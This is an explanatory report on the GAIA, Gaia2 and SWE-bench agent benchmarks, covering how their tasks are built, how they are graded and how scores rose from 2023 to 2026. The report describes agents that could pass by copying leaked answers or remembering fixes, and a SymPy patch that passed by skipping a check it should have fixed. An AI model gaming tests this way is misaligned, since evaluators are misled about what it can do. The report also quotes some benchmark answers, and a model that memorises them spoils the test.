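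One Level 3 question starts from a picture that NASA published on 21 January 2006, in which one of two astronauts looks much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller one, find out which NASA astronaut group that person belonged to, and look up how long each member of the group spent in space. It then has to exclude anyone who never flew, find the shortest time and convert it to minutes. The answer is "White; 5876". A mistake at almost any step produces a wrong answer, and the agent can't detect the mistake from the answer's format.

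### How annotators wrote and checked the questions

The researchers wrote the first questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The annotators had to base each question on a source that was unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia, and make sure that its answer would not change and did not already appear online in plain text.

Two more annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 new questions, 68% were sound as written, but at Level 3 only 47% were. The team corrected or removed the others. Writing and checking one question took about two hours of annotators' time.

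The same checks produced the human score of 92%, which is generous. It counts only valid questions, meaning those for which at least one of the two annotators gave the original answer. Questions that both got wrong were excluded, so the score could not have fallen below 50%. Also, the annotators were all based in the United States and most had a university degree, so they were a poor sample of the "average human" to whom Mialon and colleagues compared AI systems.

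### How the scorer compares answers

The prompt requires the agent to end with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and then a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. Unless the question specifies otherwise, the agent should leave out units, articles and abbreviations. The scorer removes some differences in format, depending on the type of answer, then compares the answer with the reference and gives no partial credit. In one published example, GPT-4 put a dollar sign before a sales total of 89706.00 and still passed.

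Exact matching needs reference answers that follow the format requested in the question. The question about the astronauts asks for a comma in numbers above 999, but its reference answer has none, so the scorer must ignore the comma to avoid failing an agent that followed the instructions.

### The first scores

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |
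| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4% |
| First page of web search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The last column weights each level by its number of questions.

When the researchers tested GPT-4 with plugins, they chose its tools themselves, so a person who had read the question did some of the agent's planning. ChatGPT's plugins had no API, so the researchers entered the questions by hand. For each one, they made their best guess of what it required and selected either a mode that could run code and read files or up to three third-party plugins. They often picked a link reader, a web browser and a calculator.

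The plugins also changed or disappeared from ChatGPT's store, and OpenAI had withdrawn its own search tool for a time, so a later test might not have had the same tools. Mialon and colleagues called the score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do with stable plugins that it selected automatically.

AutoGPT selected its own tools and correctly answered about one of the 245 Level 2 questions. At Level 1, it took an average of 7.6 minutes, slightly longer than a person. The paper calls its results disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone, even at Level 1, but the table shows AutoGPT ahead at that level, 14.4% to 9.1%. The first evidence that tools help on GAIA therefore depended heavily on a person choosing them.

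### Scores on the two sets since 2023

In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports GAIA scores of 67.4% for a single attempt and 72.6% for "cons@64", which takes the agent's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. Unlike pass@k, this method does not require knowing which attempt was right, but it takes 64 times as much computation as a single attempt.

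OpenAI did not say which set it had used, but its scores suggest it was the validation set. Weighting its scores for each level by the number of validation questions at that level (53, 86 and 26) gives its overall scores, while using the test set's numbers does not. Red Cell Partners, an investor in a competing agent, also says the result is from the validation set in *Trase tops Hugging Face leaderboard again*. The previous best score that OpenAI listed, 63.6%, corresponds to 105 of the 165 validation questions.

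| Date | System | Set | Score | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | Both | 15% | One |
| February 2025 | Deep Research | Validation | 67.4% | One |
| February 2025 | Deep Research | Validation | 72.6% | Most common of 64 answers |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Validation, Level 1 only | 84.9% | Average of three |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Validation, Level 2 only | 86.0% | Average of three |
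| August 2026 | NIS-Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Validation | 81.2% | Probably one |
| By April 2026 | OPS-Agentic-Search and openJiuwen-deepagent | Test | 92.4% | One submitted answer |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab | Test | 93.4% | One submitted answer |

The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini come from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which compared three scaffolds with the models' reasoning modes turned off. NIS-Agent's score is from *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026). With the older GPT-4.1, NIS-Agent scored 67.9%, about the same as a single attempt by Deep Research. Some of the other systems in that comparison used only the 103 validation questions that can be answered from text, so two scores on "the validation set" may cover different questions.

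Two systems shared the lead on Steel.dev's *GAIA* leaderboard in April 2026, one from Alibaba Cloud and one from Suzhou AI Lab and Shuqian Tech. Most of the leading systems combine models from several companies. Alibaba's uses Qwen, Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi, so its score can't be credited to any one model.

CustomGPT.ai, which sells software for building agents, took the lead in June. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) reports 281 correct answers out of 301: 91 of 93 at Level 1, 146 of 159 at Level 2 and 44 of 49 at Level 3. The company's agent leads the systems from April by three questions. The 95% confidence interval for its score, about 90% to 96%, includes the human score.

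The test set accepts one answer per question, but a team may make any number of attempts before choosing which answer to submit. *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026), on an agent from Lenovo, describes three attempts per task on GAIA and calls this pass@3. Only someone with the answer key can tell whether any of the three is right, so on the test set an agent still has to choose one.

Teams can also submit new versions after seeing their scores. The results file behind the leaderboard, described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "resultspublic"*, contains 3,384 test entries. If an agent averages 90% and its score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of ten submissions would average about 92.3% without any improvement in the agent. That gain is too small to explain the rise from 15% to above 90%, but it is large enough to determine the order of the top entries.

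### What a correct answer can hide

GAIA grades only an agent's final answer, not its steps or sources. GPT-4 without tools answered some questions for which people had needed a browser, mostly by recalling facts from its training. An agent can also reach the right answer by making two errors that cancel out, or by copying it from a page about the benchmark. Mialon and colleagues argued that people could detect this by checking an agent's reasoning, but Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* makes the reasoning trace optional in submissions.

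Copying became a problem on the validation set. OpenAI found the answers "widely leaked online" and blocked several websites during its test. Starace warns that memorised answers may have raised the best Level 1 scores in the 2026 comparison. Hugging Face has since closed the validation leaderboard, calling it no longer informative. Researchers still use the set because they can grade answers to it themselves.

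Leaked validation answers can't account for all of the progress, because scores are also high on the test set, whose answers are withheld. But one person working at the annotators' average speeds could answer all 301 test questions in about 53 hours, so the leaderboard still relies on developers' honesty. CustomGPT.ai says it blocked access to the benchmark's datasets and made its agent use live tools before submitting any answer.

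Another problem is that a web page can change after the annotators have used it. Some questions therefore name a date or version, such as Wikipedia's butterfat standards for ice cream as reported in 2020. Mialon and colleagues still expected some questions to break and suggested replacing those every year. Researchers were still using the 2023 questions in October 2026, for example in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026). Few questions seem to have broken so far. If CustomGPT.ai's agent found its answers by research, no more than 20 of the test questions could have become unanswerable by June 2026.

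### Variation between runs

Agents can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, because models choose their words partly at random and search results change. In 2023, GPT-4's Level 1 score was 9.1% with a margin of 2.5 points over three runs. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised Deep Research's score, which would not have happened if every attempt had given the same answer. The gain was largest at Level 3, from 47.6% to 58.0%. Voting helps when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, but hurts when an agent keeps repeating the same mistake.

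A much more accurate agent may behave only slightly more consistently. *Robustness on GAIA*, part of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), lists a reliability score next to each agent's accuracy. An agent with 74.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for reliability, while one with 22.0% accuracy scored 0.73. Agents also differed in how well they coped with reworded prompts, with eight scoring between 0.70 and 0.94 on a scale where 1.00 is best.

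### The claim that solving GAIA would be a milestone

Mialon and colleagues wrote that GAIA, "if solved, would represent a milestone in AI research". They suggested that a system able to solve it would arguably count as a "competent" general AI, one level above ChatGPT on a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. They also linked GAIA to the idea of t-AGI, a system that beats most human experts at most tasks when the experts have time t for each task. For GAIA's questions, t would be about 6 to 17 minutes.

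The GAIA paper does not set a score at which the benchmark would count as solved. If the human score is the threshold, agents passed it on the test set about two and a half years after publication. The first agents answered none of the Level 3 questions and the best now answers about nine in ten, which is a large advance in a useful skill.

A high GAIA score is weak evidence of general competence. The 466 questions are all in English, and many contain extra details to ensure that there is only one answer, while real users often leave such details out. No question requires an agent to post, book or upload anything. The definition of t-AGI involves a comparison with experts on "most tasks", but GAIA's human annotators were not experts, and a few hundred research questions don't represent most tasks. CustomGPT.ai, which had a commercial incentive to make more of its result, also says that a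 high GAIA score doesn't mean AGI.

### Gaia2

In September 2025, a team at Meta that included Mialon released a successor, Gaia2. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) explained that GAIA's easiest levels had become too easy and that developers were close to solving the hardest questions. GAIA was also "read-only", while Gaia2 requires agents to change things.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. People wrote 800 of them. The other 320 are altered versions of some of these, in which tools sometimes fail or the agent has to get help from other agents instead of using the apps directly. The simulated clock keeps running while a model generates its response, and messages can arrive before the model has finished.

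In one scenario, the user asks the agent to message the colleagues they are meeting that day and find out who should order the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent must order it. The agent looks up the meeting, sends the messages, waits, checks for replies and places the order. It may read freely, but the grader compares every action that changes something with a list of required actions. Details such as identification numbers have to match exactly, while a language model judges free text. The grader also checks that actions happen in the right order and on time.

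The grader catches an agent that gives the right reply after doing the wrong thing. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs it passed were correct, compared with 53% of those passed by a language model judging alone. The grader wrongly failed about 5% of the correct runs.

The 2025 models scored as follows, averaged over three runs with the same ReAct-style scaffold:

| Type of scenario | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | Claude 4 Sonnet | Kimi K2 |
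|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 79.6% | 59.8% | 36.0% |
| Carrying out instructions | 69.2% | 57.9% | 34.2% |
| Ambiguous requests | 51.9% | 24.2% | 8.3% |
| Adapting to changes | 40.4% | 38.1% | 24.0% |
| Failing tools and distractions | 35.4% | 27.7% | 18.8% |
| Working through other agents | 17.9% | 27.9% | 18.3% |
| Time limits | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Average | 42.1% | 34.8% | 20.1% |

The top systems on GAIA used far more elaborate scaffolds than the Gaia2 runs did, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. But the three models all used the same scaffold on Gaia2, and each did best at search, the skill closest to what GAIA tests. A high GAIA score would have overstated how well they handled the other scenarios.

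GPT-5 scored zero on tasks with time limits partly because it was slow. In an interview, Arize's *Meta AI Researcher Explains ARE and Gaia2*, Mialon said that GPT-5 reacted well but too late, for example by answering after six minutes when it had five. When the researchers stopped counting the time it took to generate text, its score rose to 34.4%.

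## How SWE-bench turns GitHub issues into a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned each of 2,294 fixes from real software projects into a task. GAIA's questions each have one right answer, but programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways, so *SWE-bench* grades a model's fix by running tests that the projects' own programmers wrote.

HumanEval had already graded code by running it, but its problems were single functions. A SWE-bench task comes with a whole project, averaging about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the model has to work out which lines to change. The original fix typically changed about 15 lines in one function.

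### From a pull request to a task

The projects are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each project keeps its files and their history of changes in a repository. When users find a bug or want a new feature, they open an issue, a numbered post describing it. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposal to change the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. The change can be written as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add in each file.

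Many pull requests also add a unit test, a short program that runs one part of the code and checks the result. If the bug comes back, the test fails. A merged pull request with a linked issue and a new test therefore provides a problem, a known solution and a way to check other solutions.

Jimenez and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, started with the pull requests of 12 popular projects written in Python:

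| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Collected from the 12 repositories | 93,139 |
| Merged, linked to an issue, and changing a test file | 11,407 |
| Ran properly and turned at least one failing test into a passing one | 2,294 |

The first filter was a text search for phrases such as "fixes #24", which link a pull request to an issue, and for changed files with "test" in their path.

For the second filter, the team restored each project to its state before the pull request, installed it, added the new tests and ran them. They then applied the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again, keeping a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. The team also tried to remove tasks whose tests used a function or class that the fix had introduced, because a model's fix could be correct and still fail those tests by using a different name.

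The 2.5% of pull requests that became tasks are an unbalanced sample of programming work. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 tasks and SymPy, an algebra program, supplies 386, together more than half of the benchmark. Flask, also a web framework, supplies 11. This mix affects the overall score. When Claude 2 was given the files it needed to change, it resolved 6.15% of the Django tasks but only 1.94% of the SymPy tasks.

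### When a patch counts as a fix

The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to produce a patch without seeing the tests. To grade the patch, the tester restores the project, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests.

Two groups of tests count. The fail-to-pass tests, $F$, failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The pass-to-pass tests, $P$, passed both before and after the original fix, so they check whether the patch breaks something that used to work. For a patch $\delta$,

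$$\text{resolved}(\delta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \delta \text{ applies and every test in } F\cup P \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved, with no partial credit. A test missing from the results counts as failed. Tests that still failed after the programmers' original fix don't count.

A patch "applies" if the computer can find the places the patch is supposed to change. Patches normally quote a few unchanged lines around each edit, and the computer rejects the patch if these lines don't match the file. The tester tries once to repair a rejected patch by trimming the quoted lines and correcting the line numbers. If the patch still doesn't apply, it scores zero.

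The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so in many tasks only one test checks whether the model has solved the problem.

### An astronomy bug, from issue to verdict

One task comes from Astropy, a library of software for astronomers. It can read data tables in a format called QDP, whose commands may be in upper or lower case. Astropy accepted only upper case. A user reported that a file containing the line "read serr 1 2" caused a crash, and asked the project to drop the upper-case requirement. Claude 2, then Anthropic's leading model, attempted the task as follows:

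1. The prompt contained the issue, the file that the original fix had changed, and an example of a patch.
2. Claude 2 found the pattern that Astropy used to recognise commands, which began with "READ". Its patch changed the capital letters in the pattern to lower case.
3. The tester added the hidden tests and applied the patch.
4. The one fail-to-pass test still failed. Some of the eight pass-to-pass tests now failed too, because Astropy no longer recognised commands in upper case.
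5. The task counted as unresolved.

The programmers' fix made Astropy ignore case when matching each line. It also allowed a lower-case "no" as the marker for a missing value, which the issue had not specifically mentioned.

### What the hidden tests accept and reject

As with HumanEval, a patch can pass the tests without resembling the original fix. In one task from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, a user wanted to write 1 or 0 instead of True or False for two settings. Claude 2 added 1 and 0 to the accepted values, whereas Matplotlib's programmers had changed the library to treat anything other than text as true or false. Claude 2's patch passed the fail-to-pass test and all 39 pass-to-pass tests.

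The programmers' version also treats "sharey=2" as true, while Claude 2's gives an error. The issue was only about 1 and 0, so both solutions are reasonable.

But the programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, and some of the tests fail other valid fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of an issue about a setting that had no effect in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The test requires a warning with the exact wording the programmers settled on while discussing the pull request, but the model isn't shown the test or the discussion.

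Another task, from the code checker Pylint, has tests that import a function named "get_annotation". According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), that name doesn't appear in the issue, and many working solutions therefore fail before the tests start. Jimenez and colleagues designed their second filter to catch this kind of task, but it evidently missed this one.

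Tests can also cover more than the task description does. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and its tests check all three, but the model receives the description of only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

Such faults were common in the original benchmark. OpenAI had software developers check 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. This is probably an overestimate, since three people rated each task and only the most severe rating counted, but even a perfect programmer would have scored well below 100%.

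A bad fix can also pass the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a SymPy task in which the program wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. An agent called CodeStory removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. Its patch passed, but SymPy would then accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. The original fix had corrected the check instead of skipping it.

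Some incorrect patches pass because the tester runs only the test files that the pull request changed, not the project's full set. Wang and colleagues ran all of the projects' tests on passing patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed. The patches were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a later selection of 500 tasks. The tests themselves also have gaps. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but check too little of what it does. It treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct patch, though the scikit-learn and Pylint examples show that a correct patch can fail them.

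Estimates of how many bad patches get through depend on what counts as bad. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an automated auditor to write tests that the original fix passed and the model's patch failed. The auditor produced at least one such test for 26.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Some of these patches may differ from the original fix only in harmless ways. Claude 2's Matplotlib patch, for example, did what the user asked but would count as bad under this definition if a test used "sharey=2".

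### The first scores

A whole project is too long for a prompt, so Jimenez and colleagues had to choose which files to show the models. In the main test they used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks files by the words they share with the issue, giving rare words more weight. They added files in order of rank until they reached a limit of about 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens, and reported each model's best result.

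The SWE-bench paper also reports an "oracle" test, in which the prompt contained the files that the original fix changed. This is unrealistic because finding those files is part of a programmer's job. A third version kept only the edited lines of those files and 15 lines on either side.

| Model | BM25 files | Oracle files | Edited parts of oracle files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% | 5.93% |
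| SWE-Llama 13B | 0.70% | 3.97% | Not reported |
| SWE-Llama 7B | 0.70% | 3.01% | Not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 1.74% | 3.40% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.17% | 0.52% | 1.09% |

To save money, the team ran GPT-4's first two tests on a random quarter of the tasks. Its 0% score therefore means it solved none of 574 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Claude 2 solved 45 of 2,294 tasks, or 1.96%.

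Patch format and context length probably explain much of why GPT-4 did poorly compared with Claude 2. In the BM25 test, only 15% of GPT-4's patches applied, compared with 43% of Claude 2's. GPT-4 could also take in only about 33,000 tokens, too few for the oracle files in 16% of the tasks. ChatGPT's limit was half that, too few for 42% of the tasks.

The models did worse when they wrote out whole files instead of patches, even though patches are an awkward format for a language model. Claude 2's oracle score fell from 4.8% to 2.2%. It did worse even on the shorter half of the tasks, where it had less to write.

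Jimenez and colleagues examined the test results for 1,078 of Claude 2's oracle patches that applied, and 84% did not make a single fail-to-pass test succeed. Another 26 patches passed all of the fail-to-pass tests but broke something that had worked before. If the grader had ignored the pass-to-pass tests, those 26 would have raised Claude 2's score from 4.8% to 5.9%.

Few open models in 2023 could read prompts this long. Meta's CodeLlama could, but it tended to reply with placeholders or unrelated code. Jimenez and colleagues therefore trained two versions of it, called SWE-Llama, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on issues and fixes from 37 other Python projects. They collected 19,000 examples and used about 10,000, leaving out the longest.

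With the oracle files, the larger SWE-Llama resolved 91 tasks, not far behind Claude 2's 110. Claude 2 resolved only 42% of SWE-Llama's 91, so together they resolved about 163 tasks, or 7% of the benchmark. With the files that BM25 retrieved, SWE-Llama resolved only 16. It was trained only on files that needed changing, so it learned to edit every file in the prompt, but most of the files that BM25 retrieves don't need changes.

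**Longer prompts.** More code in the prompt made the models less successful, even though it was more likely to include the right files:

| Limit on the prompt | Tasks with all the oracle files | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 26% | 1.96% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 tokens | 40% | 1.87% | 0.48% |
| 50,000 tokens | 46% | 1.22% | 0.00% |

Claude 2's first two scores differ by only two tasks, but it resolved 17 fewer tasks at 50,000 tokens than at 13,000. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble finding the faulty code among everything else. Claude 2 and GPT-4 both did better when given only the edited parts of the oracle files, which supports this conclusion.

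The projects are public, so the models might have seen some of the fixes in training. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models. With the oracle files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. But the second figure represents only about ten successes, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

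### One response and no chance to run the code

Each of these models received one prompt and wrote one patch, rather than working as an agent. It could not look for another file, run the program or find out that its patch had failed to apply. SWE-bench doesn't require this setup, because the grader accepts a finished patch from any kind of system. The first scores therefore reflect the single-response setup as well as the models' ability to program.

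The setup made many of the tasks nearly impossible. At 13,000 tokens, where Claude 2 did best, the prompt contained none of the oracle files for 65% of the tasks. A model can hardly edit a file it hasn't seen, especially when the patch has to include the surrounding lines. An agent could have searched for the missing files. If all 45 of Claude 2's successes came from the other 35% of tasks, it resolved 5.6% of those, which is close to its oracle score.

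Even with the right files, Claude 2 failed more than 95% of the tasks, so poor retrieval was not the only obstacle. The oracle prompt still left out other files that the changed code depended on, and the model couldn't test its work. In the Astropy task, running the existing tests would have revealed that Claude 2's fix had broken the upper-case commands. Jimenez and colleagues noticed such failures and suggested letting models run existing tests on their fixes before submitting them.

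Having a model think longer does not make up for a lack of access to the code. In *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?*, La Rosa, Hulse and Liu (2024) had four open models draft several plans, vote for the best one and then write several patches. The models saw the issue but none of the project's files, and they resolved no issues with or without the extra planning. This is weak evidence, since three of the four models never produced a patch that could be applied to the code.

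Another comparison from 2024 is much stronger evidence because it used the same model and tasks. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the full benchmark when it was given files retrieved with BM25 and answered in a single response, and 12.47% when it could search, edit and run code in a loop.

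## SWE-bench scores from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, the best score on SWE-bench was Claude 2's 1.96%. By February 2026 the best was 80.9%, but on a smaller and easier set of tasks, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Developers report scores on three versions of the benchmark. The full set has 2,294 tasks, SWE-bench Lite is a selection of 300 self-contained bug fixes that costs less to run, and SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that software developers have checked for faults. In 2024, OpenAI found that GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified with the same scaffold.

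### Devin and SWE-agent

The first big jump came from agents. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent that could plan a task and then use a command line, a file editor and a web browser. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives it a score of 13.86%. Devin attempted a random quarter of the full set, according to Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. With about 570 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 17%.

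Two months later, Yang and colleagues, including several of SWE-bench's creators, published SWE-agent. With GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 12.47% on the full set, which is within Devin's interval, so the scores don't show which agent was better. But the SWE-agent team released its code and measured which parts of the scaffold mattered.

Their starting point was that the ordinary Linux command line suits people better than language models. Many of its commands have dozens of options, a search can return pages of irrelevant lines, and there is no simple command that changes a few lines of a file and shows the result. SWE-agent adds a handful of simpler commands. A typical run goes like this:

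1. The agent writes a short script that reproduces the bug, and runs it.
2. It searches the project for a name that appears in the issue. The scaffold lists up to 50 matches. If there are more, it lists none and suggests a more specific search.
3. The agent opens a file. The viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time and how many lines lie above and below them.
4. The agent gives the first and last line it wants to replace, and the new text. A linter, which is a program that looks for errors in code, checks the result. If the edit has introduced a serious error, the scaffold discards the edit, shows the agent the error and asks it to try again.
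5. The agent reruns its script, and keeps editing and running until it submits a patch.

The scaffold also shortens the agent's history, keeping the last five results in full and reducing each older one to a single line. To see what each feature contributed, Yang and colleagues changed one at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite:

| Change to SWE-agent | Score on Lite |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No linter | 15.0% |
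| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

Showing search results one at a time, as many code editors do for people, was worse than having no search commands. The agent tended to look through every match, which could use up its budget or fill its prompt. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because three percentage points is only nine tasks and which tasks SWE-agent solved changed considerably from one run to the next.

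Yang and colleagues also tested an agent that had only the standard command line. Their paper's introduction reports that SWE-agent scored 10.7 points higher, but this compares SWE-agent with a worked example in its prompt (18.0%) to the plain agent without one (7.3%). The lead is 7 points when both have an example and 9 when neither does. The plain agent with an example scored 11.0%, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4 Turbo answering in a single response, so more than half of SWE-agent's gain over a single response was possible without its special commands.

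Editing remained difficult, and the linter rejected at least one edit in just over half of the tasks. Agents that began an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one rejection. Half of the successful runs finished within 12 steps, while failed runs averaged 21. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a budget above $4 per task would have helped much.

### Agentless, a fixed pipeline

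The success of SWE-agent and Devin set off a wave of increasingly elaborate agents. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether they were necessary. In their scaffold, the model never chooses what to do next. The same steps run in the same order for every task:

1. GPT-4o reads the issue and a list of the project's files and folders, and picks the files that look suspicious. A search by embeddings adds others. In 81.7% of tasks, the result included the code file that the programmers had changed.
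2. GPT-4o sees an outline of those files, with only the headers of classes and functions, and picks the relevant ones.
3. It reads the full code of these parts and chooses where to edit. It does this four times, which gives four sets of locations.
4. It writes ten patches for each set, 40 in total.
5. It writes up to 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. The scaffold runs them on the faulty code and selects one that does.
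6. The scaffold runs that test and the project's existing tests on the patches, filters out the worse ones, and submits the most common patch among the rest.

Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 32.0%, at an average cost of $0.70. In the same comparison, SWE-agent scored 23.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost $1.62. No other open-source system scored as high as Agentless, though several companies' closed systems did better, up to 43.0%. Part of the lead over SWE-agent could have come from the change of model, but the result on Verified suggests otherwise. There, GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless, according to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

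The method of choosing among the patches greatly affected how many tasks were resolved. When Xia and colleagues picked the most common patch without running any tests, they resolved 77 tasks. Using the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the test written by GPT-4o raised it to 96, even though many of GPT-4o's tests were poor. Of the 213 that reproduced a bug, only 94 showed the bug as resolved when run on the programmers' own fix. A perfect choice among the 40 patches would have resolved 126 tasks.

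Unlike the single-response approach of 2023, Agentless calls the model many times and runs the code. It keeps much of what had made agents successful and removes only the model's freedom to decide the next step. A fixed order suits SWE-bench because every task has the same outline (find the code, change it, check the change). It would be much less useful for the varied tasks in WebArena.

Xia and colleagues also read all 300 Lite tasks. They found that 4.3% of the issues contained the exact fix, 10.0% lacked information needed to solve the problem, and 5.0% proposed a misleading solution.

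### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to judge how far its models could work autonomously, but the results would be misleading if many of the tasks were impossible. In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified to replace both the full set and Lite.

They recruited 93 developers who knew Python to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, rating from 0 to 3 how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any reviewer was enough to remove the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for possibly unfair tests. The screening removed 68.3% in total, including tasks with other faults.

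About 539 tasks passed the screening. OpenAI cut these to a round 500 by keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

Verified is easier than the full set because it has fewer impossible tasks, as intended, but also fewer long ones. The developers estimated that 22% of the tasks in the full set would take more than an hour, compared with 9% in Verified. When OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated length, agents still did better on Verified, most clearly on the shorter tasks. The smaller share of long tasks therefore can't explain the whole rise in GPT-4o's score from 16% to 33.2%.

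The estimates are for an engineer who knows the project, and they may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a small trial in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks rated at under 15 minutes. Still, most of the tasks are small. The programmers' fixes in the shortest category changed five lines on average, and 87% of Verified tasks are bug fixes. Nearly half of the Verified tasks come from Django.

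### Scores on Verified

| Date | Model | Scaffold | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Without custom scaffold | 62.3% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom scaffold | 70.2% |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Agentless | 57.6% |
| July 2025 | Not named | mini-SWE-agent | 65% |
| August 2025 | Best published score | Not named | 74.9% |
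| February 2026 | Best published score | Not named | 80.9% |

The figures for Claude and DeepSeek come from Brand and Denain, and the last two come from OpenAI. The July 2025 score comes from the SWE-bench website. According to the site, mini-SWE-agent consists of only 100 lines of Python. It is a much simpler scaffold than SWE-agent, and it scored almost twice as high as Agentless had a year earlier.

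Even within Verified, these scores don't all cover the same tasks, because some tasks fail to run on some developers' machines, for example when their tests need an internet connection. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later repaired the faulty ones and used all 500. A model that passed 75% of 477 tasks would score 71.6% on the full 500 if it failed the other 23. The real effect is probably smaller, because the missing tasks are not all hard.

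Epoch AI, a research institute, runs the benchmark itself on 484 tasks. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, then retested key models. Their scores rose significantly although the models hadn't changed, so Epoch AI's default chart now omits the earlier results.

### The flawed tests that remained

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising by only 6 points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It ran o3, its reasoning model of 2025, 64 times on each task and selected the 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every fault they reported.

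The audit, published on 23 February 2026, found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular implementation, as with the Pylint function whose name isn't in the issue. In 26, the tests covered behaviour that wasn't in the issue, as in the SymPy task that described only one of three problems. The other seven had various faults.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of Verified. If they were all impossible and every other task was sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. A system that scored higher would have passed some tests it could not have passed by reading the issue and the code. It might have guessed the right name, inferred it from the project's conventions, or remembered the fix from its training data.

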